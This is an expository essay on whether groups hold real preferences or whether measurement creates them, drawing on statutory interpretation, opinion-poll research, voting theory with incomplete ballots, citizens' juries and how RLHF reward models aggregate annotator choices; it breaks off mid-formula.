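The legal scholar Einer Elhauge argues that a judge in this position need not rely on her own opinion of scooters. Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, starts from contracts. If a contract doesn't specify when payment is due, courts make it due on delivery because most parties would want that, without claiming that these parties intended it. For statutes, he proposes default rules that do the most to satisfy "enactable preferences". Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Estimating Statutory Default Rules*, defines these as political preferences that could and would become law if the issue were on the legislative agenda, because enough elected officials share them.

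Applied to the by-law, this means estimating what the council would have passed if scooters had come up. Suppose a judge can read it narrowly, so that all scooters are allowed; in a middle way, so that only slow ones are; or broadly, so that none are. Elhauge works through a case with three such readings, where the narrow and middle readings each have a 30 percent chance of matching the legislature's preference and the broad one has a 40 percent chance. A reading one step away from what the legislature wanted causes 10 units of dissatisfaction, and a reading two steps away causes 20. The expected dissatisfaction is:

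- Narrow: 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 11
- Middle: 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 7
- Broad: 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 9

The judge should therefore choose the middle reading, although the council is more likely to have enacted the broad one. Elhauge proves that the middle reading is the best choice among any three readings along a line, as long as each extreme has less than a 50 percent chance of being what the legislature would have enacted. Moving from an extreme to the middle helps unless the legislature prefers that extreme, which is less likely than not.

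This is a sensible way to limit the harm from a bad guess, but it can hide cases where there is no view to guess. Elhauge explains in a footnote that his percentages are relative. If there were a 50 percent chance that the legislature would have deadlocked, and chances of 20, 15 and 15 percent that it would have enacted the three readings, he would enter the readings as 40, 30 and 30 percent. The calculation therefore gives the same result whether the council would certainly have made some decision about scooters or would quite likely have made none.

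Shepsle's argument also applies with more force here than to enacted laws. If the 1988 councillors' preferences would have formed a cycle, the rule they would have passed depends on which motion the chair would have put to a vote last. Elhauge could count the chair's habits among the facts about the political process. But if no fact about the chair determines which order she would have chosen, what the council would have enacted is indeterminate.

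Elhauge would not always look to the council of 1988 in any case. He argues that courts should instead follow the current legislature's preferences where official action reliably shows them. He thinks even the enacting legislature should favour this rule, because it would gain influence over how courts interpret all older laws while it is in office, and lose influence only over how they interpret its own laws later. If today's council has licensed a scooter-hire scheme that uses the path, a court would have good evidence of what the current council wants, but it would not have discovered what the council of 1988 thought.

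### Prompting a decision

When neither the old legislature's preferences nor the current one's are clear, Elhauge sometimes recommends a different kind of default rule, under which the court deliberately picks a reading that may well not match the legislature's preferences because it is more likely to provoke the legislature into settling the matter itself. That reading must raise the chance of a response enough to outweigh the risk of imposing the wrong rule in the meantime.

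If a court bans scooters from the path, the hire company will probably ask the council to change the by-law within weeks. If the court allows them, the walkers who object may never organise. So a ban is more likely to make the council consider the question, even if the court suspects that most councillors would allow scooters.

Elhauge's real example is the *Hamdan* case, in which the United States Supreme Court read statutes in favour of the rights of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. He thinks a response from Congress was entirely predictable because the detainees had so little political influence. Congress did override the decision, and Elhauge says that this made clear what its enactable preferences were. The override shows what Congress was willing to enact after the ruling, but it is weaker evidence that Congress had the same preference beforehand, because legislators may have formed their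 views while drafting the response.

This uncertainty about the past may not matter much to a court that needs a rule. The court's estimate of the legislature's preference can be accurate only if there is such a preference, or at least some fact about what the legislature would have done. But the court can also prompt the legislature to decide, which can work without either, because the legislature can form its view as it replies.

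It does require a legislature that notices and can act. Elhauge reports that about 10 percent of the Supreme Court's decisions about statutes expressly invite Congress to override them, but he cites a study finding that fewer than 2 percent of its interpretations of statutes attracted enough public attention for anyone to poll on them. A divided legislature may notice and still fail to respond, in which case its silence doesn't show that it approves of the court's reading.

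## Do opinion polls find views or produce them?

Pollsters can prompt the public to form views it did not have before, just as a court that provokes a legislature into replying may get an answer that did not exist when the court ruled. A survey about the footbridge would also collect many non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real view on the question, and the published percentages would look just like those for the library's opening hours. A poll can report a figure for the whole group even when most of its members have no view, whereas a voting rule can only combine the views that members have.

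### Opinions about laws that do not exist

Researchers have tested how readily people answer by asking about laws on which nobody could have a view. The most famous example comes from March 1947, when the magazine *Tide* reported that the market researcher Sam Gill had asked Americans about a "Metallic Metals Act". Respondents could call it a good move for the United States, a good thing to leave to the individual states, all right for foreign countries but not at home, or of no value. Seventy percent reportedly gave an opinion. The article did not describe the sample or how hard the interviewers had pressed for a reply. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser later looked for documentation of the survey, found none, and concluded that the story was only an anecdote.

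One experiment asked a national sample about two real but extremely obscure laws, and between 26 and 31 percent offered opinions on them, according to the review *Nonattitudes* (Smith 1981). George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati invented a "Public Affairs Act", and 33 percent of a sample from the Cincinnati area took sides on it. In one of the team's experiments, the share with an opinion fell from 24 percent to 4 percent when people could say that they hadn't thought much about the issue. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tried different forms of question on three invented issues. They concluded that people answer largely because the question, and the way interviewers handle "don't know", put pressure on them to answer.

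*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports on face-to-face interviews held in Britain in August 2006. Interviewers told respondents that Parliament was considering either a Monetary Control Bill or an Agricultural Trade Bill, and asked how far they supported it. Neither bill existed, but 15 percent of those asked about the first supported or opposed it, as did 11 percent of those asked about the second. Roughly another fifth to a quarter chose "neither support nor oppose", which Sturgis and Smith suspect was a way to express uncertainty without admitting ignorance. People who described themselves as interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest just beforehand. People who knew more about politics were less likely to give one, though the evidence was clear only for the agricultural bill.

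These answers were not random. Supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents by two to one. Labour voters were more likely than others to support the agricultural bill, perhaps because they took it to be about aid to poor countries, which was in the news. Smith describes the reasoning behind many such answers. A respondent who favours measures against inflation supposes that a "Monetary Control Act" must be one, and so supports it. In Schuman and Presser's survey the act was real, but it dealt with bank regulation. The pollster recorded the respondent's view about inflation as a view about the act.

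Party names have a similar effect. In 2013, the news site HuffPost and the polling company YouGov asked about the Public Affairs Act online, with "unsure" as one of the options. They told 334 American adults that some people wanted to repeal it. Nine percent agreed, 6 percent disagreed and 85 percent were unsure. They also polled two other groups, each of more than 600 people. They told one group that President Obama wanted the repeal, and 39 percent of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3 percent of Democrats. They told the other that Republicans in Congress wanted it, and 28 percent of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4 percent of Republicans.

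Jones reports in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?* that YouGov found a weaker effect in Britain, but warns that the samples were small. Labour voters who heard no party's position split 12 percent to 11 over repeal. Among those who heard that some Conservative politicians wanted repeal, 10 percent were in favour and 24 percent against. When the politicians were described as Labour, 19 percent were in favour and 4 percent against.

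### Stable opinions and random answers

Experiments with invented laws show that some people will answer without having a view, but not how often this happens on real issues. The American political scientist Philip Converse tried to find out from a panel survey. As Smith explains, it asked the same people the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The correlation between answers given two years apart was typically only 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would mean that everybody kept the same position and 0 that earlier answers did not help predict later ones.

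Converse rejected the obvious explanation, that people had changed their minds, because the national totals hardly moved. Conversions in each direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly. Answers four years apart also correlated about as strongly as answers two years apart. If opinions had been drifting steadily, a correlation of 0.4 after two years should have fallen to about 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) after four.

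He proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a real opinion that never changes and everyone else answers at random each time. Suppose that 400 people out of 1,000 have fixed opinions, evenly divided, and the other 600 toss a coin. Between the first two interviews, 300 of the coin-tossers change sides. The other 300 repeat their answers by luck and look like people with opinions. At the third interview, 150 of the 300 who switched do so again, and so do 150 of the 700 who had seemed consistent. The correlation between answers at any two interviews is 0.4, however far apart the interviews are.

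One of Converse's questions was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private businessmen. The model predicted the answers almost perfectly, and it came close on his other questions. In the most extreme case, this reading of the data implied that up to 80 percent of people had no real position, even though interviewers had told everyone at the start that they did not need to have an opinion on every question.

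In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) used the same panel to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. Once he allowed for the vagueness of the questions and the answers on offer, he found that almost none of the inconsistency was the respondents' fault. For example, someone who wants private power companies and public housing has two clear opinions but no good way to answer the question about power and housing, and may agree one year and disagree the next.

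Achen and Converse disagree about whether the public's attitudes are unknown or missing. If Achen is right, respondents have attitudes that poor questions measure badly and better questions would reveal. If Converse is right, the people who answer at random have no attitudes for any question to reveal.

The panel could not easily settle the matter, because with yes-or-no answers and evenly divided opinion, three interviews give the same results whether 60 percent of the public have no attitude or everybody has one. The 400 people with fixed opinions and the 600 coin-tossers could be replaced with 1,000 people who all have a real leaning but answer imperfectly. Half of them would agree with the statement about 82 percent of the time, and the other half about 18 percent of the time. There would still be 300 people who switch between the first two interviews. At the third, 150 of them would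 switch back, and 150 of the other 700 would switch for the first time. The correlation would still be 0.4 over any interval. A fourth interview would begin to separate the two cases, since about 475 people would give the same answer every time if 600 were tossing coins, compared with about 445 if everybody had a leaning.

In 1979 Robert Erikson concluded from another analysis of the panel that the black-and-white model could not be literally true. Smith agrees with Converse that many answers come from people who have no attitude, but he thinks people range from having no attitude, through loose and changeable ones, to firm ones. If he is right, even a perfect survey would find some people who neither clearly have an opinion nor clearly lack one.

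### Does averaging reveal the missing attitudes?

Later researchers tried to reduce measurement error by asking several questions about the same subject and averaging the answers. Ansolabehere, in *Using Multiple Measures to Gauge and Reduce Survey Error*, attributes the error to vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents. In 2008, Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder argued from averaged answers to many questions that stable opinions are widespread among the public, at least on broad subjects.

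If single answers correlate at 0.4 from one survey to the next and their errors are independent, averages over ten equally good questions correlate at about 0.87. But a high correlation for the whole sample does not show that everybody has an attitude. Suppose that 400 people out of 1,000 each take one side on all ten questions in both surveys, while the other 600 toss a coin for every answer. The coin-tossers' averages fall mostly near the middle and the other 400 averages fall at the two ends, so the correlation is again about 0.87.

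Sceptics argue that the stability of people's answers depends on what they know. Converse had already found that respondents who had shown concern about an issue without prompting gave much more stable answers to the standard questions on it, almost as stable as party loyalty. If vague wording were the whole problem, these people should have wavered too, because they heard the same words. A defender of Achen could reply that people who follow a debate can tell what a vague question refers to. Their knowledge would then help them express an attitude, and less informed people might have attitudes that they cannot match to the question.

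People can also have an attitude without knowing many facts. Smith points out that a free-market conservative can oppose raising the minimum wage without knowing its current level, because she opposes any minimum wage. He thinks an opinion requires some information, but admits that it is hard to say what.

Averaging answers across questions also measures a general attitude rather than a view on a specific issue. A woman's answers to ten questions about the government's role in the economy may show that she consistently favours private enterprise, but she may still have no view on who should own the local power station. A council could learn from such an average that residents generally dislike commercial sponsorship and still not know whether they object to a particular sponsor for one footbridge.

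### Answers made from whatever comes to mind

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued in 1992 that most people have no ready-made opinion on most issues, only a mixed collection of considerations for and against. In their view, people answer an interviewer's question from the considerations that happen to be in mind.

A resident might believe that a sponsor's money would pay for a new handrail and also that company names are ugly. If the interviewer has just asked about council tax, she may think of the handrail and favour the sale. If the earlier questions were about historic buildings, she may oppose it. Her answer isn't random in either case, because it rests on something she believes, but it isn't an imprecise measurement of a settled opinion about the footbridge either.

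On this account, people can have a view to a greater or lesser degree. If nearly all of a resident's considerations favor the same answer, she will give that answer whatever the interviewer asked beforehand, and we can reasonably say she had a view before the interview. If her considerations are evenly balanced, the order of the questions decides her answer. We could know every one of them and still not know which answer was her real one, because she had never weighed them against each other. Her position is then like the town's on the mill site.

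In a book published that year, Zaller wrote that most of what pollsters measure "does not exist except in the presence of a pollster". He later softened his view of how far politicians and the media can shape opinion, and said that the public, even if poorly informed, can recognise and focus on what matters to it.

### How guesses become a majority

If enough respondents have no view, a poll can report a majority opposite to the one among respondents who do. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 residents about selling the footbridge's name. Before being asked, 120 were in favour, 180 were against, and 700 had never thought about it.

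If the 700 answer as if by tossing a coin, the poll will show about 470 in favour and 530 against. Opponents still lead, but by 6 percentage points instead of 20. Now suppose the question mentions that the money would pay for repairs, and 60 percent of the 700 say yes. The result is 540 in favour and 460 against. The newspaper reports that 54 percent of residents support the sale, although 60 percent of those with an opinion oppose it.

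More generally, let *q* be the share of respondents who have a view, *p* the share of them in favour, and *g* the share of everyone else who say yes. The reported support is

*qp* + (1 − *q*)*g*.

When *g* is exactly one half, guessing narrows a majority but doesn't reverse it, because reported support is above one half only if *p* is. In the footbridge example, the result reverses if *g* rises above about 54 percent. About 67 percent of the British respondents who gave an opinion on the imaginary Monetary Control Bill favoured it, well above that threshold.

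The usual remedy is to offer a "don't know" option. Smith reports that this typically raises the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 percentage points. Many pollsters still leave the option out because they fear that people with opinions will use it to avoid the effort of answering.

Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans eight policy questions online and randomly gave half of them a "don't know" option on every question. Everyone could skip questions, but respondents without the option did so only 10 times out of 19,240. Those with the option declined to give an opinion 15 percent of the time overall, and 38.5 percent of the time on whether to keep the federal estate tax, which applies to property that people leave when they die. One respondent, who had first said "don't know" about the tax and later met the same question without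 that option, complained in a message, "I have absolutely no idea if it should be kept in place or eliminated".

When people could say "don't know", average support for the more popular side fell from 67.3 percent to 58.8 percent, and three majorities disappeared, on the estate tax, capital gains tax and COVID vaccine mandates. With 38.5 percent undecided about the estate tax, one side would need more than 81 percent of the remaining respondents to have a majority of all respondents.

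Among the people who took a side, however, the balance of opinion barely changed. The average shift was one percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the largest was three. This is good evidence for pollsters who only want to know which side leads among people willing to choose. It is much weaker evidence that "most Americans want" the policy, because those who didn't take a side may want neither outcome.

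The overall balance can also hide a change among people who know little about politics. Those respondents split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had no "don't know" option, as they would if many were guessing. When they had the option, only 39 percent of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. The option hardly changed knowledgeable respondents' answers. It also made little difference to the result on questions such as the minimum wage. On abortion, 98 percent of people who gave an opinion felt fairly or extremely sure of it.

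People are probably less likely to have settled views on technical questions about AI policy, as with the estate tax, than on abortion. Respondents may have firm views about whether AI companies should answer for the harm they cause, but few will have considered how much computing power a company should be able to use before it needs a licence. A poll that forced them to choose an answer about the licence would produce a percentage whether or not they had a view before being asked.

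People who answer "don't know" may still have a view. In the American election studies of 1956 and 1960, a third or more of the people who took no side said that they were unsure or that it depended. Smith treats these people as ambivalent, because they had some attitude to the issue but could not choose. Others say "don't know" to protect their privacy, to finish the interview sooner, or to avoid admitting to an unpopular opinion. So a poll that forces a choice can count views that don't exist, but offering a "don't know" option can miss some real ones. A pollster who asked both whether people had thought about the footbridge and whether they were torn could at least report the two groups separately.

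### Bourdieu's three objections

In a 1972 lecture, published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu objected to three assumptions that he found in every opinion poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have equal value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

Bourdieu disputes the idea that everyone can have an opinion by pointing to the people who give none. Women give no opinion more often than men, especially on political questions, and less educated people do so more often than others when a question demands knowledge. Leaving these people out changes the result. In his example, 20 percent of people favour the government, 50 percent do not, and 30 percent give no reply. If a newspaper drops the 30 percent, support becomes 29 percent and opposition 71 percent. The opposition still leads, but it now looks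 as if everybody has taken sides. Elkjær and Wlezien's results support Bourdieu on this point, at least for unfamiliar issues.

Bourdieu objects to giving all opinions equal value because opinions in real life are forces. A minister of education responds to telephone calls and visits from the heads of important institutions because these people can make trouble for him. Bourdieu therefore thinks that a simple percentage describes the state of opinion badly. He is right that it is a poor guide to what the minister will do. But if most residents want the library open on Sundays, that is still the majority's preference even if the minority includes the mayor's friends. Equal counting is part of what many people mean by a town's preference, which is a separate question from who has influence.

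Bourdieu's objection about which questions are worth asking is that pollsters make people respond to someone else's idea of what is at issue, which he calls the imposition of a problematic. He and his colleagues searched the files of French polling institutes for questions about education. They found fewer than twenty from 1960 to 1963, but more than two hundred from the years after the student protests of May 1968. Pollsters often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, but very rarely whether teaching methods should change. Bourdieu concludes that the questions reflected what worried the government.

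People can answer an imposed question truthfully. Residents may have firm views about Sunday opening even if they would rather have talked about the library's leaking roof. The problem is more serious when people answer a different question from the one the pollster meant. Bourdieu gives the example of asking whether education should be "structured". Some people take this to be about how society should work, while others take it to be about whether children should behave. The pollster adds their answers together, and the total may not describe anybody's view of either subject.

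He concludes, more narrowly than his title suggests, that public opinion does not exist in the form pollsters suppose, as a sum of separate opinions that exist before anyone collects them. He accepts that groups with organised interests have opinions, and that people who do not reply may have deep inclinations that would guide them in a crisis. He also grants that polls usually predict elections well and can be useful to social scientists who interpret them carefully.

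Bourdieu suggests that polls would be more realistic if they were less neutral. Interviewers would describe the positions that parties, unions and other groups had already taken, and people would place themselves among them, as they do in ordinary political life. On this view, telling people where Obama stands makes a poll better. That is plausible for a real bill that the parties are about to fight over, because the answers may show how voters will divide once the debate begins. But the Public Affairs Act did not exist, so when Republicans rejected Obama's position on it, their answers could only reflect what they thought of him.

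Pollsters have a good reply to Bourdieu's picture of the minister and his telephone. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, points out that not everyone is engaged enough to contact a representative, and that less involved people may disagree with the most vocal. An official who gave up polls because some respondents have no real view would hear mainly from people who know whom to call. In the footbridge example, those people could be the sponsor and a few angry neighbours. If a poll found 12 percent in favour, 18 percent against and 70 percent with no opinion, the council would learn that neither side spoke for most of the town.

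## How can an unmeasured view be told from a missing one?

One way to tell an unknown view from an indeterminate one is to collect more evidence and see whether the uncertainty shrinks, as it would for the library's hours but not for the mill site. This works only if we separate the uncertainty caused by missing answers from the uncertainty caused by competing voting rules.

For this to work, we have to separate the uncertainty that comes from missing answers from the uncertainty that comes from competing voting rules.

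### Missing ballots and competing rules

Suppose 100 members of a club vote yes or no on a proposal, and 20 of the ballots have not arrived. If yes leads 52–28, the majority is already certain, because 20 more noes would still leave yes ahead 52–48. If yes leads 45–35, the final result could be anything from 65–35 in favour to 55–45 against. The noes need at least 16 of the missing ballots to win. That would happen less than 1 percent of the time if the absent members voted by coin toss, but late voters may differ from early ones, so the result is unknown until the missing ballots are counted.

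A completion is one way of filling in the missing answers. A *possible winner* wins in at least one completion, and a *necessary winner* wins in all of them. Konczak and Lang introduced these terms in 2005, and *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) defines them formally. At 52 to 28, yes is a necessary winner. At 45 to 35, yes and no are both possible winners and neither is necessary.

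These definitions hold the voting rule fixed and vary the missing answers. The agreement test holds the answers fixed and varies the rule. To do both, let *K* be the set of completions, *R* the set of admissible rules, and *r*(*k*) the option that rule *r* picks from completion *k*. There are four possibilities:

- Every rule picks the same option in every completion. The group has a determinate favourite and we know what it is.
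- The rules agree with one another in every completion, but the option they pick depends on the completion. The group has a determinate favourite and we don't know what it is.
- The rules conflict in every completion. The group has no determinate favourite, and the missing ballots cannot supply one.
- The rules agree in some completions and conflict in others. We don't yet know whether the group has a determinate favourite.

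Mackie's voters can illustrate the last possibility. Suppose only 80 of the 100 ballots have arrived. Of these, 32 rank the candidates A, B, C, 28 rank them C, B, A, and 20 rank them B, C, A. The table shows who wins under four rules for some of the ways the other 20 voters might have voted.

| The missing 20 ballots | Plurality | Instant runoff | Pairwise majority | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
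| All B, C, A | B | B | B | B |
| All A, B, C | A | A | A | B |
| All C, B, A | C | C | B | B |
| Divided like the first 80 | A | C | B | B |

A full count would remove the differences down a column, which come from missing ballots, but not the differences along a row, which come from the choice of rule. Opening the missing ballots will reveal a clear favourite if they all rank B first, but if they divide like the others, we will have Mackie's original profile, on which the rules conflict.

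The table leaves out most of the completions. B wins in every row under Borda, but B is not a necessary winner even under that rule, because C would win by 116 points to 100 if all 20 members ranked the candidates C, A, B.

Checking every completion can also be difficult. *Spatial Voting with Incomplete Voter Information* (2023) reports that when voters have given only partial rankings, finding possible winners is NP-complete for all pure scoring rules except plurality and antiplurality. This means that no known method stays fast on every large problem. We might therefore have all the available ballots and still not know which options could win.

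### A committee with both problems

*Dealing with Incomplete Agents' Preferences and an Uncertain Agenda* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2009) studies groups that vote on options two at a time, when some preferences are missing and nobody has fixed the order of the votes. In one example, the three members of a committee cast 1, 2 and 2 votes. The first member ranks the options A, B, C. The second prefers B to A but has not said where C belongs. The third puts B last but has not said whether she prefers A or C.

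The rankings can be completed in six ways, and A beats B by three votes to two in all of them. In four, A also beats C, so A wins whatever the order of voting. In the fifth, the second member ranks the options C, B, A and the third ranks them C, A, B, so C beats both rivals. In the sixth, the second member ranks them B, C, A and the third ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the option that enters the voting last wins.

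The committee may therefore clearly prefer A, clearly prefer C, or have no clear preference, and the chair can find out which by asking more questions. It makes sense to ask the third member first, because if she prefers A to C, A wins in every remaining completion and the chair can stop. If she prefers C, all three outcomes are still possible and the chair has to ask the second member too. If their answers produce the cycle, the committee has no clear preference and the chair has nothing left to ask.

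Pini and colleagues point out that a group can stop collecting preferences once the remaining votes cannot change the result. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) calls information a "certificate" if it gives the same winners however the missing preferences are filled in. A certificate is relative to a voting rule, so proving that B must win under Borda does not establish that B would win under plurality.

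All of this assumes that the members have preferences where the record has gaps. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, ask whether a gap means "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence", and show that the answer affects what we can infer. Suppose we learn that someone prefers nothing to A. If she has a complete ranking without ties and we have seen only part of it, A must be her favourite. If she has never compared A with some of the other options, we can conclude only that she ranks none of them above A. Likewise, if the committee's second member has no opinion about C, the completions are not guesses about what he thinks.

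### Signs that a member has no view

Cailloux and Destercke propose a testable definition of preference. A person prefers one option to another if she feels drawn to it when she sees both, and if this attraction persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes in context. So answers that change when questions are repeated, reworded or reordered suggest that she may have no preference.

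The weakest of these signs is that people change their answers when a question is repeated. The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice several times often choose differently. But they might have complete preferences and occasionally make mistakes in expressing them, which is also one explanation of the unstable answers in Converse's panel.

Changes that follow a pattern are harder to dismiss as slips. In a study by Tversky and his colleagues, people considered two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean all of it for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people asked to choose, 48 percent picked the full clean-up. Another 170 people were given a matching question, which asked for a missing figure that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who answered, for example, that the partial clean-up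 would be as good as the full one if it cost $400,000 must prefer it at its real price of $250,000. By this measure, only 12 percent of the second group favoured the full clean-up.

If the two groups were alike to begin with, the method of asking determined the answer for at least a third of their members. Yet a majority favoured the cheaper programme under both methods, 52 percent under one and 88 percent under the other. A group can therefore have a majority preference that does not depend on how the question is asked, even when many of its members have no such preference. In a sample of 104, 52 percent is too close to half to prove that this happened here.

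Researchers can also look for a missing preference more directly, by letting people say they can't compare the options or by seeing whether people will pay a small amount to postpone the decision. A resident who would pay a pound to answer the footbridge question next month probably hasn't made up her mind, although she may just expect to know more about the sponsor by then.

### What deliberation adds

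People who have not thought about a question may still be disposed to answer it in a particular way once they do. Deliberation is an attempt to find out what that answer would be. *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* explains that a citizens' jury's recommendations are supposed to represent what the wider public would recommend if it could learn about the issue and discuss it. This claim about a hypothetical public could be true even if the actual public has no view.

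James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls are the best-known design. The organisers recruit a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and randomly assign them to small groups. Discussions alternate with sessions where experts answer questions, and participants fill in anonymous questionnaires before and after.

The discussion itself may produce the result. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* warns of group polarization, in which discussion moves a group's members further in the direction they already leaned. Two groups from the same population would probably start with the same leaning, so they could drift to the same extreme position even if hardly anyone held it beforehand.

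Deliberative Polls seem largely to avoid this. Researchers pooled 21 of them, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups, and measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. The average participant's opinion on an issue moved by about 0.20, and a whole sample's average moved by about 0.09. A small group's average moved towards the nearer extreme only 45 percent of the time. It moved towards the initial opinions of the men, or of the richer or better-educated members, slightly less than half the time. Members' opinions drew closer together in about 60 percent of cases, but only a little. It probably helps that these polls do not ask the groups for a joint decision and that the organisers discourage shows of hands.

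*Beyond Polarization* (2026) also links changes of opinion after deliberation to well-reasoned arguments, which participants take up selectively. This is a good sign for the quality of the discussion, but an argument that someone has never heard before could give her a new view. Defenders of deliberation often assume that each person has one attitude she would reach with unlimited information and thought. If thoughtful people could reasonably end up on either side, depending on which argument they heard first, there may be no such attitude to uncover.

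### Do parallel groups reach the same view?

Tully, Bozentko and colleagues (2018) ran two citizens' juries in Greater Manchester, reported in *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records*. Each jury had 17 members, lasted three days, and heard the same five witnesses. The jurors considered whether a health service body should link patients' records, and who should then be allowed to use them. The table shows how many in each jury would have given access to three of the organisations they considered.

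| Who wants the records | Jury 1 before | Jury 1 after | Jury 2 before | Jury 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insurer setting its premiums | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| A drug company considering new research | 7 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| A local authority planning care homes | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The juries' view of the insurer is the one most likely to have existed all along. Both juries were heavily against the insurer at the start, and three days of evidence and argument hardly changed that.

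The juries also agreed about the drug company, but here both moved from a majority against access to a majority in favour. Anyone who had said beforehand that the public supported access would have been wrong about these 34 people. The jurors may have already cared about finding new treatments and only needed to learn how researchers use records. In that case, the juries helped to uncover a disposition to support access, which is different from a view the jurors already held.

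The juries ended on opposite sides on the local authority. With so few jurors, that is weak evidence that the public has no settled disposition. If we randomly divided the 34 final answers into two groups, the gap would be at least this large about 30 percent of the time. The second jury's unchanged total is also misleading, because six of its members changed their minds, three in each direction.

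A later pair of juries produced a clearer split. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry to choose between three AI systems. The most accurate system gave no explanation of its decisions, the least accurate gave a full one, and the third was in between on both. Both juries followed the same five-day programme. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the most accurate system, and 33 did so for matching donated kidneys to patients. For screening job applicants, the Manchester jury divided equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the one in between.

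Randomly shuffling those 36 votes would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time. But this was the most divided of four scenarios, and jurors who have talked for a week do not vote independently. The gap could reflect a difference in local opinion between the two cities or the course each discussion happened to take, and we would need several juries from each city to find out which.

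Agreement between juries has a similar weakness, because both juries in each pair heard the same evidence. An unusually persuasive witness could move both in the same direction. When researchers tracked opinions through three juries on Scottish wind farms, the information phase had a more consistent influence than any other phase, including the discussion that followed. A stronger test would give some juries different witnesses and briefing papers, chosen by different organisers who were each trying to be fair. If those juries also came to support the drug company, it would be reasonable to say the public was disposed to do so. If the result varied with the organisers, continued agreement among juries on the original programme would not show such a disposition.

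### Where the tests fail

People may answer a question consistently without having a view on its subject, because they are reacting only to its wording. Another sample would probably favour the imaginary Monetary Control Bill too, because the name sounds like a good idea. Repeating the question would not reveal this, but changing the bill's name might. The jurors' answer about the insurer seems more likely to reflect a view, since a mere reaction to the word "insurance" would have had to last through three days of discussion.

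Researchers also have to decide which changes to a question are irrelevant. Cailloux and Destercke treat a change as irrelevant if it leaves the description of the options the same. A pollster who mentions that the money from selling the footbridge's name would pay for repairs has added to the description. A resident who then changes her answer may have held the same view all along, that she would sell the name only for a useful purpose.

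Unstable answers are just as hard to interpret. In a vote during Tully and colleagues' first jury, 8 of the 17 members said that the health service body need only publish its plans, without letting patients opt in or out. In the closing questionnaire, only 2 chose that option. The vote offered two choices and the questionnaire five, which may have affected the answers. But one juror said that the discussion had changed their mind, which implies that they had held an earlier view.

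Uncertainty can also fail to shrink when there is a fact to find, as with what Russians thought of Rasputin in 1916.

Uncertainty can also shrink when there was no view to find, which is a more awkward problem for pollsters. If researchers interview the same residents about the footbridge every month, the answers may become more consistent only because the interviews have made people think about it. The researchers can check by adding people who haven't been asked before. If the newcomers' answers are as consistent as everyone else's, the views probably existed already. If only the regular respondents' answers have become more consistent, the interviews may have created their views, although practice can also make people better at expressing a view they already had.

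## What does preference learning do with a question the group has not settled?

Developers of language models also collect people's answers, but to train a model rather than to report on the public. In preference learning, annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer pools many of these choices and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a single score. Further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring replies. Developers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

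The scores measure what the annotators want if they all want the same thing. Otherwise, the scores have to combine their different preferences somehow, as a voting rule does, even if the developer never chose a rule.

### One score for every reply

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let *r*(*x*) be the score of reply *x*. The chance that a person chooses *x* over *y* is

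1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*)])),

where exp is the exponential function. This is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators compare only two replies, and 60 out of 100 choose *x*, the best fit puts *x* ahead by about 0.41, because the formula then gives 60 percent.

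*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noise around a shared truth. Condorcet's model of voting has the same limit, because it treats the 40 in the minority as mistaken even when people want different things from a reply.

The fitted scores are numbers, so they rank all the replies without gaps or cycles, whatever the annotators think. This includes replies that nobody has compared, because the reward model is a neural network that can score new text. If the town's residents had only compared replies about parks and libraries, the reward model would still score a reply in favour of selling the footbridge's name.

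### Pooled choices and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when annotators differ, Bradley-Terry scores fitted to their pooled choices rank the options exactly as the Borda count does. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is choosing. The proof assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of options is equally common, and a reward model that can give each option any score.

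The reason is fairly simple. At the best fit, no small change to *x*'s score can improve the predictions. This happens when

Σ Pr(*x* over *c*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *c*),

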